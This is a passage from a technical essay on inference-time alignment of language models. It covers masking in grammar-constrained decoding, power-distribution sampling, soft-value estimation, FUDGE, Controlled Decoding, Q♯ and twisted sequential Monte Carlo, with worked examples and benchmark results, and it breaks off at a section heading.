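A common shortcut, masking, sets a token's probability to zero only when that token makes the requirement impossible to meet. Both first tokens can still lead to a final B, so masking leaves A at 0.8. At the second token, it removes A, leaving only B. Masking therefore produces AB with probability 0.8 and BB with probability 0.2, though BB should appear less than 5% of the time.

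Masking is the best-reward shortcut in another form. It keeps a token if any valid completion exists, however unlikely the model is to write one. This divides each valid response's reference probability by the share of probability that the mask keeps at each step. The result is 0.4/0.5 for AB and 0.02/0.1 for BB, so responses gain proportionally more when the mask keeps less probability along the way.

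Software uses this kind of masking to make models produce valid program code or data files. A grammar defines which strings are valid, and a parser checks after each token whether the text can still be completed into a valid string. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that this masking distorts the model's distribution. Their term "expected future grammaticality" means the probability that an unconstrained continuation is valid. This probability is exp(V/β) again, and masking replaces every positive value of it with 1.

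They asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string that ends with a 1. Without a grammar, about 90% of its strings did. They then used masking to impose a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1, and only 30% of the outputs ended with a 1. The model assigned about equal probability to 0 and 1 as the first digit, and once it had written a 0, the mask forced it to complete 00000, which had a probability below 10⁻⁸ under the model without the mask.

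#### Learning the missing factor from past samples

Park and colleagues proposed a correction called adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures, or ASAp. It starts with ordinary masking, which sets the estimate of exp(V/β) to 1 at every prefix that might still become valid. After each sample, ASAp works backwards from the last token. It replaces the estimate at each prefix with the average of the estimates one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities, with zeros for forbidden tokens. This applies the averaging equation for exp(V/β) only to prefixes the sampler has visited. The estimates never fall below the true values, and they converge to them as samples accumulate.

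On the two-token example, ASAp starts with the probability of A at 0.8. If the first sample is AB, the estimate for A drops to its true value of 0.5 while the estimate for B stays at 1, so the probability of A falls to 0.4/0.6 = 0.667. This is further from the correct 0.952 than masking was. If the first sample is BB, the probability of A rises to 0.976, which is slightly too high. After both samples, the probability is exact. Partly corrected values can be worse than uncorrected ones because the policy depends on differences between values, and correcting only one value can increase the error in the difference.

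The same difficulty appeared in larger experiments. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B with each method on 15 string-manipulation problems, 15 problems about fixed-width binary numbers and 6 sentence-parsing problems. They compared the average model probability of the outputs with its target value and summed the squared errors over the problems in each group. With ASAp, the total fell from 2.259 to 1.242 on strings and from 1.852 to 0.802 on binary numbers, but rose from 0.109 to 0.159 on parsing. On some problems, the KL divergence from the target had barely improved after all 2,000 samples.

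Matching the model's distribution did not reliably produce more correct programs either. On one binary-number problem, ASAp gave 1,588 correct samples and masking gave 12. On a problem where ASAp converged slowly, it gave 69 and masking gave 363, because masking's bias happened to favor the most likely answer. Across the string problems that both could solve, ASAp was correct 73% less often.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains the slow convergence by treating ASAp as sampling without replacement, in which each failure removes one invalid string from future draws. When invalid strings are common, their number grows exponentially with length, and the method is hardly faster than drawing unconstrained responses and discarding the invalid ones. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) tries to generalize across prefixes by using the parser's state as a summary of the prefix. It learns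 the correction from 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar. The summary omits differences in wording that don't matter to the grammar, even though they may affect what the model writes next. It can also lag behind the text, since a token that completes only part of a keyword may leave the parser's state unchanged.

Another option is to train the model until it needs less correction. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning. It compares the result with methods that draw ten samples and reweight them, in one case to undo the masking bias. On the Gloss task, its trained model scored at least 0.554 with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. The untrained model scored 0.339 with greedy decoding, and no sampling method meaningfully improved on that. These methods also score how faithful an output is to its source, so the comparison does not isolate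 the effect of the masking bias.

### Lowering the temperature at each token

Sampling at temperature τ raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and renormalizes. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each next-token probability before renormalization, which makes likely tokens likelier. Without the renormalization, this would also square the probability of every response.

The squared probabilities of AA, AB, BA and BB are 0.16, 0.16, 0.0324 and 0.0004, which sum to 0.3528. A model that samples responses in proportion to these squares picks A first with probability 0.32/0.3528 = 0.907. Halving the temperature at each token instead raises this probability to 0.64/0.68 = 0.941. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) attributes the difference to the per-token normalizing constants, which depend on the prefix.

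The general target, proportional to π_ref(y|x)^α with α above 1, is known as the power distribution. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that it is the tilted target for a particular reward, the reference model's own log-probability of the response, with α = 1 + 1/β. Squaring corresponds to β = 1. The soft Bellman decomposition therefore applies, and it takes a simple form, which Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive directly:

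$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto \pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)^{\alpha}\,\zeta(sa),\qquad \zeta(sa)=\sum_c \pi_{\rm ref}(c\mid sa)^{\alpha}$$

Temperature sampling uses the first factor but leaves out ζ, the future term. In the example, ζ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after A and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after B. Multiplying 0.64 by 0.5 and 0.04 by 0.82 gives 0.32 and 0.0328, and normalizing these gives the correct probability of 0.907 for A. At the last token no future remains, so temperature sampling matches the correct policy there.

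The factor ζ is large when the model's probability is concentrated on a few completions. Tomihari and Sato express this through Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If two tokens are equally likely under temperature sampling, the power distribution gives more probability to the one with the more predictable continuation. B therefore loses less probability under the power distribution than under temperature sampling.

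*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives an example in which the two methods disagree about which first token is likelier. Token a has one possible continuation, and the pair has probability 0.40. Token b has two possible continuations, and each pair has probability 0.25. These probabilities add up to 0.90, but only their ratios matter to the comparison. Squaring the pair probabilities and then adding them for each first token gives 0.160 for a and 0.125 for b. Temperature sampling adds before squaring, which gives 0.160 for a and 0.250 for b.

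#### Sampling from the power distribution

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their program extends the response by a block of 192 tokens at low temperature. It then regenerates everything after a random position in the text so far, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule based on the two versions' probabilities. After ten attempts it moves on to the next block. While a response is unfinished, the target is the prefix's own probability raised to the power α, which leaves out ζ, and the method relies on later rewriting to correct early tokens.

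Ji and colleagues instead estimate ζ, which equals the average of π_ref(c|sa)^(α−1) over completions c drawn from the reference model. At each step, their program takes the eight most likely candidates, which are blocks of tokens in the experiments, and averages this quantity over eight continuations of each. Each average is unbiased, but the probabilities are ratios of averages, so they are slightly biased. To reduce the bias, the program uses the jackknife, which repeats the calculation with each continuation left out in turn and combines the results. Without the jackknife, scores fell by 4.29% on average.

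Both groups used α = 4 and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. The tests were MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA (198 science questions). For comparison, they included the same model after training on mathematics problems with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Ji and colleagues report these shares of correct answers:

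| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.496 | 0.329 | 0.278 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.690 | 0.512 | 0.353 |
| Power distribution, Metropolis–Hastings | 0.748 | 0.573 | 0.389 |
| Power distribution, estimated ζ | 0.758 | 0.604 | 0.409 |
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 0.789 | 0.591 | 0.384 |
| GRPO | 0.785 | 0.537 | 0.399 |

Most of the gain on MATH500 comes from lowering the temperature, which needs no information about the future. Metropolis–Hastings adds about 6 points to the 19 from temperature, and according to Karan and Du it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The two power samplers differ by five tasks on HumanEval and four questions on GPQA. Estimating ζ has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 0.22 minutes per prompt on MATH500 instead of 2.5.

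Two other papers also make sampling more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial responses in parallel and reweights them. It runs 7 to 40 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings and matches or beats its accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, find that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few clustered positions where the next token is uncertain. Rewriting at random positions therefore wastes most of the effort, so their sampler concentrates on the uncertain ones.

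#### Predictable text and correct text

A toy problem from Ji and colleagues shows how ζ affects the choice of first token. A model answering "what is 2+2" starts with PLAN with probability 0.4 or GUESS with probability 0.6. It gives the right answer 95% of the time after PLAN and 55% of the time after GUESS. With α = 4, PLAN has probability 0.165 under temperature sampling and about 0.55 under the power distribution. PLAN gains because its continuation is predictable, so it would have the same probability under the power distribution if the model gave the wrong answer 95% of the time after PLAN.

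Tomihari and Sato make the condition exact by showing that, as α increases, expected accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance, under the power distribution, between correctness and the response's log-probability. Sharpening therefore helps when likelier responses tend to be correct and hurts when they tend to be wrong. In their MATH500 runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling scored 0.714 and temperature sampling 0.683, even though temperature sampling produced text with a higher average log-probability per token (−0.061 against −0.077). So the advantage of power sampling in these runs cannot come simply from producing likelier text. In the two-token example, half temperature also gives a higher average log-probability per response than the squared target (−0.965 against −0.993).

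*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) independently tested Karan and Du's power sampling and found no clear benefit. The test used Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.75% and greedy decoding 13.33%. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling scored 10.00%, the same as ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 and below greedy decoding at 11.11%. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is highly predictable once it starts, so a target that favors predictable continuations may well encourage it.

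## Estimating soft values and adding them to the logits

With a two-token vocabulary, we could list every completion and calculate the soft values exactly. For a real language model, a program has to estimate them. Using the estimates is the easy part. The target's next-token probabilities are proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(V(sa)/β), so the program divides its estimate V̂(sa) for each candidate token by β, adds the result to the frozen model's log-probability and applies a softmax:

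$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\mathrm{softmax}_a\Big(\log\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)+\hat V(sa)/\beta\Big)$$

Adding the soft values to the logits works as well as adding them to the log-probabilities, because the two differ by one constant per prefix. V(s) also cancels, as does any error shared by all the candidates.

An error in one candidate's value does not cancel, and dividing by β magnifies it. At β = 0.1, overestimating a token's value by 0.5 multiplies its odds against the other tokens by e⁵, about 148.

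### Averaging over sampled completions

The definition of the soft value suggests an estimator. Draw n completions of sa from the reference model, score them, and compute

$$\hat V(sa)=\beta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

The average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but the resulting estimate of the soft value is too low on average. The logarithm flattens as its argument grows, so an average that is too high raises the estimate by less than an average that is too low by the same amount lowers it. For large n, the shortfall is about β/(2n) times the variance of exp(R/β) divided by its squared mean.

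Suppose a correct response gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0, and the reference model completes sa correctly 1% of the time. At β = 1, the soft value is 0.0170, and estimates from 16 completions average 0.0162. At β = 0.1, the soft value is 0.540, but the estimates average only 0.108. In 85% of attempts, none of the 16 completions is correct, so the estimate is 0 and the token's weight in the softmax is 221 times too small. If exactly one completion is correct, the estimate is 0.723 and the weight is six times too large. With a thousand completions, the average shortfall drops below 0.01.

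Graded rewards can make the soft value even harder to estimate. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have variance 1, so suppose that completions have normally distributed rewards with that variance. The completions that contribute most to the average of exp(R/β) then have rewards 1/β standard deviations above the mean. Such completions are common at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 they lie ten standard deviations out and will practically never be sampled. The soft value is then 5 above the mean reward, while a thousand completions give an estimate only about 2.6 above it. Real rewards may have no such tail, but a thousand completions are too few to tell. An estimate from n completions never exceeds the highest reward in the sample and never falls more than β log n below it, so at small β it is close to that reward.

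Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this estimator in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* to label the steps of mathematical solutions. They then used the labels to train a process reward model, a network that scores each step. They drew 16 completions per step and set β to 0.5 for one generating model and 0.1 for another. At β = 0.1, a step with one correct completion out of 16 gets a label of 0.72, and a step with eight gets 0.93. At β = 0.5, the labels are 0.17 and 0.72.

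When the trained network chose the best of several solutions, accuracy was 1% higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 2–3% higher on MATH than with existing process reward models. This is weaker evidence for soft values than it looks, because a network that fitted the soft-value labels perfectly would choose the same solution as one that perfectly fitted the fraction of correct completions. With a 0-or-1 reward, the soft-value label always rises with that fraction, so both rank steps in the same order, and each solution was scored by its worst step. The gain must therefore come from how the network fits noisy labels.

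Zhang and colleagues also derive a formula for completions from the tuned model:

$$V(s)=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{-R(sc)/\beta}\big]$$

Here the worst completions dominate the estimate, which is too high on average. In the example with a 1% success rate and β = 0.1, the target succeeds 99.6% of the time. Sixteen completions sampled from it are all correct 93% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1 instead of 0.540. Anyone who keeps sampling completions while tuning the model has to move from the first formula to the second as the model changes.

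Sampling takes a lot of computation under either formula. The 1.5 million step labels for each generating model required about 24 million completions. A program that scored 20 candidates with 16 completions each, at every position of a 100-token response, would generate about 1.6 million tokens to produce those 100. *Energy-based decoding* samples in a different arrangement. As *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) describes it, the decoder draws whole responses and new endings from the frozen model and needs no training. (The symbol β in that paper means the reciprocal of β here.)

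### Predicting whether a response will pass

A trained network can replace most of this sampling, because it learns from completions of many different prefixes. The simplest case is the 0-or-1 reward. Let p(sa) be the probability that the reference model, continuing from sa, earns the reward. Then

$$e^{V(sa)/\beta}=1+\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)\,p(sa)$$

so a classifier that predicts p(sa) provides the soft value for any β. At β = 0.1, the weights are proportional to p(sa) + 0.000045. Unless success is extremely unlikely, the program can simply multiply the reference probability by p(sa), which is Bayes' rule for a response that passes.

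In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) build a decoder on Bayes' rule without mentioning KL penalties or soft values. They label each finished text by whether it has some attribute, such as formality, and train a classifier to predict that label from every prefix of the text. At each step the decoder adds the classifier's log-probabilities to the language model's logits. To save time, it considers only the language model's 200 most likely tokens.

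Yang and Klein asked GPT-2 Medium to complete 154 rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The second line had to rhyme with the first, keep the meter and end a sentence. Small classifiers trained on 10 million GPT-2 generations raised the success rate from 0 to 44%, while fine-tuning GPT-2 on similar data reached 21%. In one line that had to rhyme with "fear", the model wrote "pretty" first, which left room for "clear" as the tenth syllable.

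A second task, keeping text on a topic, shows why the classifier has to predict later text. One baseline added a fixed bonus to the logits of words associated with the topic. Its outputs contained an average of 0.14 related words from a separate test list, fewer than the unguided model's 0.22. Using a classifier to predict whether topic words would appear later raised the average to 0.59.

The correction is exact only if the classifier's probabilities describe the reference model's own completions. The poetry task approximately meets this condition because its classifier was trained on GPT-2's generations. For formal translation, Yang and Klein trained the classifier on a separate corpus of labeled sentences. This classifier may recognize formal writing well but still misestimate the probability that the translation model will finish a sentence formally.

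### Regression on expected reward

Controlled Decoding extends this idea to graded rewards, but with a different objective. Write U(s) for the reference model's expected reward from prefix s. Mudgal and colleagues choose the next-token distribution at each unfinished prefix to maximize

$$\lambda\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[U(sa)-U(s)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

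where λ corresponds to 1/β. Their Theorem 2.1 gives the unique solution:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\,e^{\lambda U(sa)}$$

The proof is the one-token argument from the backward derivation, with expected reward as the earnings from each token.

The theorem is correct, but its solution is not the tilted target, because U(sa), unlike V(sa), leaves out the tilting of later tokens. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-level formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level one. In their abstract, they say they sample from a solution to "the RL objective", which has to mean the per-step objective.

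#### Two training losses

Both losses in the paper train a network U_θ, the prefix scorer, by squared error. CD-FUDGE draws responses from the reference model and uses the final reward R as the label for every prefix:

$$\tfrac12\sum_t\big(U_\theta(s_t)-R(x,y)\big)^2$$

The final reward is a noisy but unbiased label for U(s_t), so the gradient is on average the same as if U(s_t) were the label.

CD-Q keeps R as the label for the finished response. For an unfinished prefix, it uses the network's own predictions one token later, averaged over the reference model's probabilities:

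$$\sum_a\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\,U_\theta(sa)$$

The training program treats this label as a constant when computing the gradient. The responses can come from any source because the formula contains the reference probabilities. But training requires access to the reference model and to predictions for every possible next token.

#### Tokens and blocks

The tokenwise decoder adds λU_θ(sa) to the logits. The blockwise decoder draws K continuations of M tokens from the reference model, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. This applies best-of-K sampling, which normally selects among whole responses, to one block at a time. The blockwise decoder does not sample from either the per-step optimum or the tilted target.

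With a 0-or-1 reward, the blockwise decoder selects the same block whether it scores blocks by expected reward or by soft value, because both rise with the probability of success. The choice matters when rewards are graded, or when a decoder uses the size of a score as well as its rank.

The experiments used a small PaLM 2 model. With response length as the reward, blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 reached about the same length and estimated KL divergence as ordinary best-of-K with K = 50. Tokenwise decoding gave a better trade-off between length and divergence than PPO, DPO and IPO, which change the model's weights. On helpful and harmless dialogue, tokenwise decoding was little better than these baselines. Blockwise decoding did much better, though not as well as best-of-K. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but again did worse than best-of-K. The KL figures for the blockwise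 methods are upper bounds from a formula, so the comparisons probably understate their advantage.

Prefix scorers can be tested on finished responses, where the expected reward is just the reward. A perfect scorer would then agree with human preferences as often as the reward model does. On dialogue, the reward model agreed with the human choice in 70.9% of test pairs, while the prefix scorer CD-Q agreed in 63.1%. CD-Q therefore loses a good deal of the reward model's information even when there is no continuation to predict.

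#### What speaks for expected reward

Tilting toward higher expected reward at every prefix cannot lower the expected reward of the whole response below the reference model's. This held even in the two-token example, where the tilt shifted the first token's probabilities in the wrong direction. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) gives another justification for the exponential tilt, which is that it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference among all next-token distributions whose expected value reaches a chosen threshold. The multiplier λ must vary by position to meet the threshold exactly.

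Expected rewards are also much easier to estimate. With a 1% success rate, the average of 16 rewards has a standard error of 0.025. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives an error of 0.25 in the logit, compared with 5.4 for the soft-value estimate when no completion succeeds. The same scorer works for every λ. The expected value of helpfulness plus brevity is the sum of the two expected values, so a user can combine separate scorers in any proportion without retraining. Soft values do not add up this way, because the logarithm of an average of products is generally not the sum of the logarithms of the two averages. Mudgal and colleagues combined expected-reward scorers by subtracting a length score while decoding for helpfulness, which kept responses from growing longer but made them somewhat less helpful.

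The scorer also worked on two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, about as well as best-of-K. It had learned the expected rewards of the small model's completions, so this result shows that the scorer is useful with the larger models but doesn't show that it reaches either model's exact optimum.

### Learning the distribution of returns

A return R is the total reward a completion earns. *Q♯* trains a network to predict the full probability distribution of the reference model's returns from each prefix and token. The decoder then computes the soft value by averaging exp(R/β) over the predicted distribution. With this method, an estimate can be easy to learn and still lead to the right target. The predicted distribution does not depend on β, so one network still works for every β.

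For a 0-or-1 reward, the network predicts a single success probability and is trained with binary cross-entropy. For graded rewards, it can divide the range of rewards into bins and predict a probability for each. Unlike in CD-Q, the labels don't depend on the network's own predictions, so ordinary supervised learning is enough. However, when high rewards are rare, a small error in their predicted probability can still greatly distort a token's weight. If the true chance of earning 1 is zero and the network predicts 0.001, then at β = 0.1 the token's weight is 23 times too large.

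Training has to cover the prefixes that the guided model will reach. The program therefore generates text with the current guided policy up to a random position, completes it with the reference model and records the return as a label. The labels describe the reference model's completions, as the formula requires, even though the guided policy generated the prefixes. The program adds the new examples to the earlier data, retrains and repeats.

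#### Argument and guarantee

The argument against expected reward uses a small tree similar to the two-token example. Going left always earns 0.1. Going right, the reference model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. As β shrinks, Controlled Decoding settles on going left and earns 0.1, while the optimal policy goes right and takes the branch that earns 1.

*Q♯* also claims that the optimal policy has a lower KL divergence than Controlled Decoding when the reference model rarely goes left. The published limit for the optimal policy's divergence is log(1/p_R), where p_R is the reference model's probability of going right. This limit omits the second choice, which adds log 20, or 3.0 nats. With that term included, the claim holds only under the stricter condition that the reference model goes left less than one-twentieth as often as it goes right.

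The convergence theorem assumes that the network can represent the true return distribution and that its training procedure predicts nearly as well over time as the best fixed network. Data collection must also try a uniformly random token at the position where the reference model takes over. The shortfall in J, averaged over rounds of training, then goes to zero. In the worst case it shrinks like one over the square root of the number of rounds, and faster when returns from the same prefix vary little. For 0-or-1 rewards, the bound does not grow exponentially in 1/β, but it does grow as the reference model's chance of success falls. It is also proportional to the vocabulary size, so with tens of thousands of tokens it still proves convergence but is little help in estimating how much data is enough.

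#### Experiments

The main tests used mathematics problems, a learned value network with one billion parameters, and β = 0.1 by default. For training, the program drew 16 responses per question and discarded the questions on which all 16 were right or all 16 were wrong. Accuracy is the percentage of single responses with the right answer:

| Reference model and test | Unguided | Expected reward | Q♯ | KL, expected reward | KL, Q♯ |
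|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The accuracy gains over expected reward are small, between 0.6 and 2.2 points, but the difference in KL divergence is large. The formula for 0-or-1 rewards explains why. Suppose two tokens lead to success with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. At β = 0.1, the soft value favors the first by a factor of 1.8, while expected reward favors it by e⁴, or about 55. Halving β leaves the first factor at 1.8 but raises the second to about 3,000. When success is unlikely, expected reward favors the better token too little. With probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 at β = 0.1, the soft value favors the first token by a factor of 9.6, and expected reward favors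 it by only 1.09.

At this β, the Q♯ rule is also almost identical to FUDGE's. The experiment therefore tests the Q♯ formula against the one in Controlled Decoding, but any advantage over FUDGE would have to come from the larger network and the additional rounds of data.

The results are still far from the tilted target. If the KL figures are nats per response, Llama 3 8B with Q♯ has J = 0.784 − 0.1 × 2.65 = 0.519 on GSM8K, compared with 0.691 for the unguided model. The guided model has a lower J than the unguided one in all four rows, which could not happen with exact soft values. Small errors add up over a long response. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 in the logits of the likely candidates add about 0.011 nats of KL per token, or more than 2 nats over 200 tokens.

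A one-billion-parameter value network can guide a much larger model. It raised the MATH accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a three-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. For Llama 3 70B, the gain was about one point, and the accuracy of majority voting over eight answers fell slightly. In separate validation tests on GSM8K, training on every prefix after the switch to the reference model gave 82.3% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for training on only one. Replacing the classification loss with squared error lowered accuracy to 81.4%, while a second round of data raised it to 83.5%.

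In another experiment, GPT-2 models had to find a path through a star-shaped graph. They had learned in pretraining to pick the first step at random. Three methods that train the model's weights did not fix this, but Q♯ nearly always found the correct path. Guidance by expected reward worked about as well as Q♯, so the result supports value guidance in general, not the soft value in particular.

Later papers do not always make clear which value they estimate. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), for example, starts from the KL-regularized optimum but describes the Q-value that guides its choice of candidates as expected future reward. A reader can often tell what such a method estimates from its training labels. If the network learns to predict a graded R by squared error, it estimates the expected reward. With a 0-or-1 reward, the labels are not enough to tell,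 because both methods need p, the probability that the reward is 1, and differ in the formula that turns p into a weight.

### The cost of scoring candidates

A value network can take a prefix and output one number for every possible next token, as a language model does with its logits. This adds one network pass per generated token. Alternatively, the network can take the prefix and one candidate token and output a single number. This second design was more accurate in the Q♯ tests (82.3% versus 81.4%), but with 50,000 candidates, a simple implementation needs 50,000 passes per generated token.

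*Q♯* makes the second design practical by scoring only the reference model's 20 most likely tokens. In preliminary tests, this performed about as well as scoring all of them. The program enters the prefix once, followed by all 20 candidates, and masks attention between the candidates, so a single pass gives all 20 values. However, discarding the other tokens changes the reference model and may rule out the first step of a rare but excellent response.

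Blockwise decoding needs fewer calls to the scorer and more generated text. With K = 6 candidates and blocks of 32 tokens, the program generates 192 tokens and scores six blocks for every 32 tokens it keeps. That is as much generation as best-of-6, but the user sees the first text after one block instead of waiting for six complete responses. Mudgal and colleagues found that smaller blocks gave a worse trade-off between quality and divergence. With a model already tuned with DPO, K = 8 did about as well as K = 32 with the original model. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) defines its value function for the tilted target directly and also tests blockwise decoding, including a version that accepts or rejects blocks at random.

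Each reward usually needs its own value network, and each network needs a forward pass at every token. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merges the networks' parameters beforehand, by averaging or another method, so that only one value-network pass is needed per token. The merged network only approximates the combined predictions of the separate ones.

The version that takes the least compute uses no value network while decoding. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds one fixed number per vocabulary token to the logits at every position. Many commercial interfaces allow this, even when they don't give access to the model's weights. To estimate the number for token a, the method sums exp(R/β)/π_ref(a|s) over the occurrences of a in sampled responses and divides by the number of sampled positions. Dividing by the reference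 probability corrects for common tokens appearing more often. The result is an unbiased estimate of the average of exp(V(sa)/β) over positions. Adding a smoothing constant before taking the logarithm keeps rare tokens from receiving extreme values.

Adding a fixed vector to the logits is exact only if the differences in V(sa) between tokens are the same at every prefix. Cohen and colleagues bound the loss when this holds approximately. For a reward between 0 and 1 and a 500-token response, their bound guarantees an improvement only if the fixed vector is within about 0.03 of the correct logit adjustment at every prefix, measured over the entire vocabulary. They still report gains over the unmodified model on mathematics and reasoning tests. A fixed vector can plausibly encourage a model to finish sooner or format its answer properly, but it cannot favor "thin" after one prefix and discourage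 it after another.

| Method | Quantity estimated | Data needed | Target with exact estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions, as in Zhang and colleagues | Average of exp(R/β) | Scored reference completions for every candidate | Tilted target |
| FUDGE, Yang and Klein | Probability of passing | Pass-or-fail labels on reference responses | Reference model conditioned on passing |
| Controlled Decoding by token, Mudgal and colleagues | Expected reward | Scored reference responses; for CD-Q, scored responses from any source plus the reference model | Per-step optimum, which generally differs from the tilted target |
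| Controlled Decoding by block, Mudgal and colleagues | Expected reward | Same as by token | Best of K blocks at each step |
| *Q♯* | Distribution of returns | Scored reference completions of prefixes from the guided policy | Tilted target, for any β |
| Fixed logit bias, Cohen and colleagues | Average of exp(V/β) for each vocabulary token | Scored reference responses with token probabilities | Tilted target only if one adjustment suits every prefix |

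## Correcting for errors in the estimated values

A decoder that adds estimated soft values to the logits never revises a token, so a small bias can repeat at every position. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows this with a three-token vocabulary of a, b and c. The reference model gives each token a probability of 1/3, and a response passes if it contains no c. The target therefore gives a and b a probability of 1/2 each at every position. Suppose the estimate of exp(V/β) is exact for prefixes ending in b but 10% too high for prefixes ending in a. The decoder then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524.

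The bias is too small to notice in a single token, but the excess of a's grows in proportion to the length, while random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length. The total variation distance between the decoder and the target, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, is 0.19 for 100 tokens, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000, out of a maximum of 1. At β = 0.1, the 10% error corresponds to an error of less than 0.01 in the soft value, which would be very accurate for a value network. In general, if no estimate is off by more than e, J falls short of its maximum by at most 2He for a response of H tokens.

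Estimates can also be correct but late. In another example from the same paper, responses consist of zeros and ones, the reward is the share of ones, and β is 1/H. The target picks 1 with probability 0.73 at each position. If each prefix gets the soft value of the prefix one token shorter, all candidates for the next token score the same. The decoder then samples from the reference model, and J is 0.12 too low for responses of any length. Real value networks may well lag like this, because a finished sentence or proof step is easier to judge than an unfinished one.

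In both examples, the estimates contain evidence of the error, but the decoder discards it. Write ψ(s) for the estimate of exp(V(s)/β), and compare it with the average of the estimates one token later:

$$g(s)=\frac{\sum_a\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\,\psi(sa)}{\psi(s)}$$

Exact values satisfy the averaging equation, so g is 1 at every prefix. With the biased estimates, g is 0.95 after an a and 1.05 after a b. With the late estimates, it is 0.54 after a 0 and 1.46 after a 1. The softmax normalizes the scores at each prefix separately, so g never affects the output.

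If the estimates are wrong but g is still 1 everywhere, they are the exact soft values for a slightly different reward. The intermediate values then cancel along the response, and the error does not grow with length. Training a value network by regression does not guarantee this condition. Values defined through a language model's own next-token probabilities meet it automatically, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* suggests that this is why such values seem to guide decoding better.

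### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses the discarded ratio. It extends many partial responses in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops others. Zhao and colleagues decide which are promising using a twist function ψ, which assigns a positive number to every prefix. The partial responses of a given length should then follow the distribution proportional to π_ref(s|x)ψ(s).

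Under the tilted target, the probability of a prefix is its mass, π_ref(s|x) exp(V(s)/β)/Z(x). The two distributions agree if ψ(s) is exp(V(s)/β) times a constant, so this is the optimal twist. The constant can differ between lengths, since the program only compares partial responses of the same length. (The β of Zhao and colleagues is 1/β here.)

The program starts with K copies of the prompt, where ψ is 1, and repeats three steps for each position.

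1. For each partial response s, draw a next token a from a proposal distribution q(a|s).
2. Give the extended response the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}\cdot\frac{\psi(sa)}{\psi(s)}$$

with exp(R/β) in place of ψ(sa) at the last token.

3. Draw K partial responses from the current K, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. (After the last token, draw just one and return it.)

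The reference model can serve as the proposal, but many of its tokens may lead to texts with low reward. The guided decoder, with q(a|s) proportional to π_ref(a|s)ψ(sa), is a better choice, and Zhao and colleagues prove that it minimizes the variance of the weight at each step. The weight is then g(s), whichever token the program draws. At the last token, this proposal would need the reward of every possible ending, so the program uses a learned estimate instead, and the weight corrects for the difference.

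In the two-token example, tilting by expected reward gave B as the first token with probability 0.121, although the correct probability is 0.369. If the same faulty scores are used as twists, so that ψ(A) = e¹ and ψ(B) = e^0.4, all weights are equal after the first token and no resampling is needed yet. The weights correct the error at the second token, where they are 1 after A and 4.26 after B. The returned response starts with B with probability 0.25 when K = 4 and 0.34 when K = 16, and this probability approaches 0.369 as K grows.

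#### What resampling does

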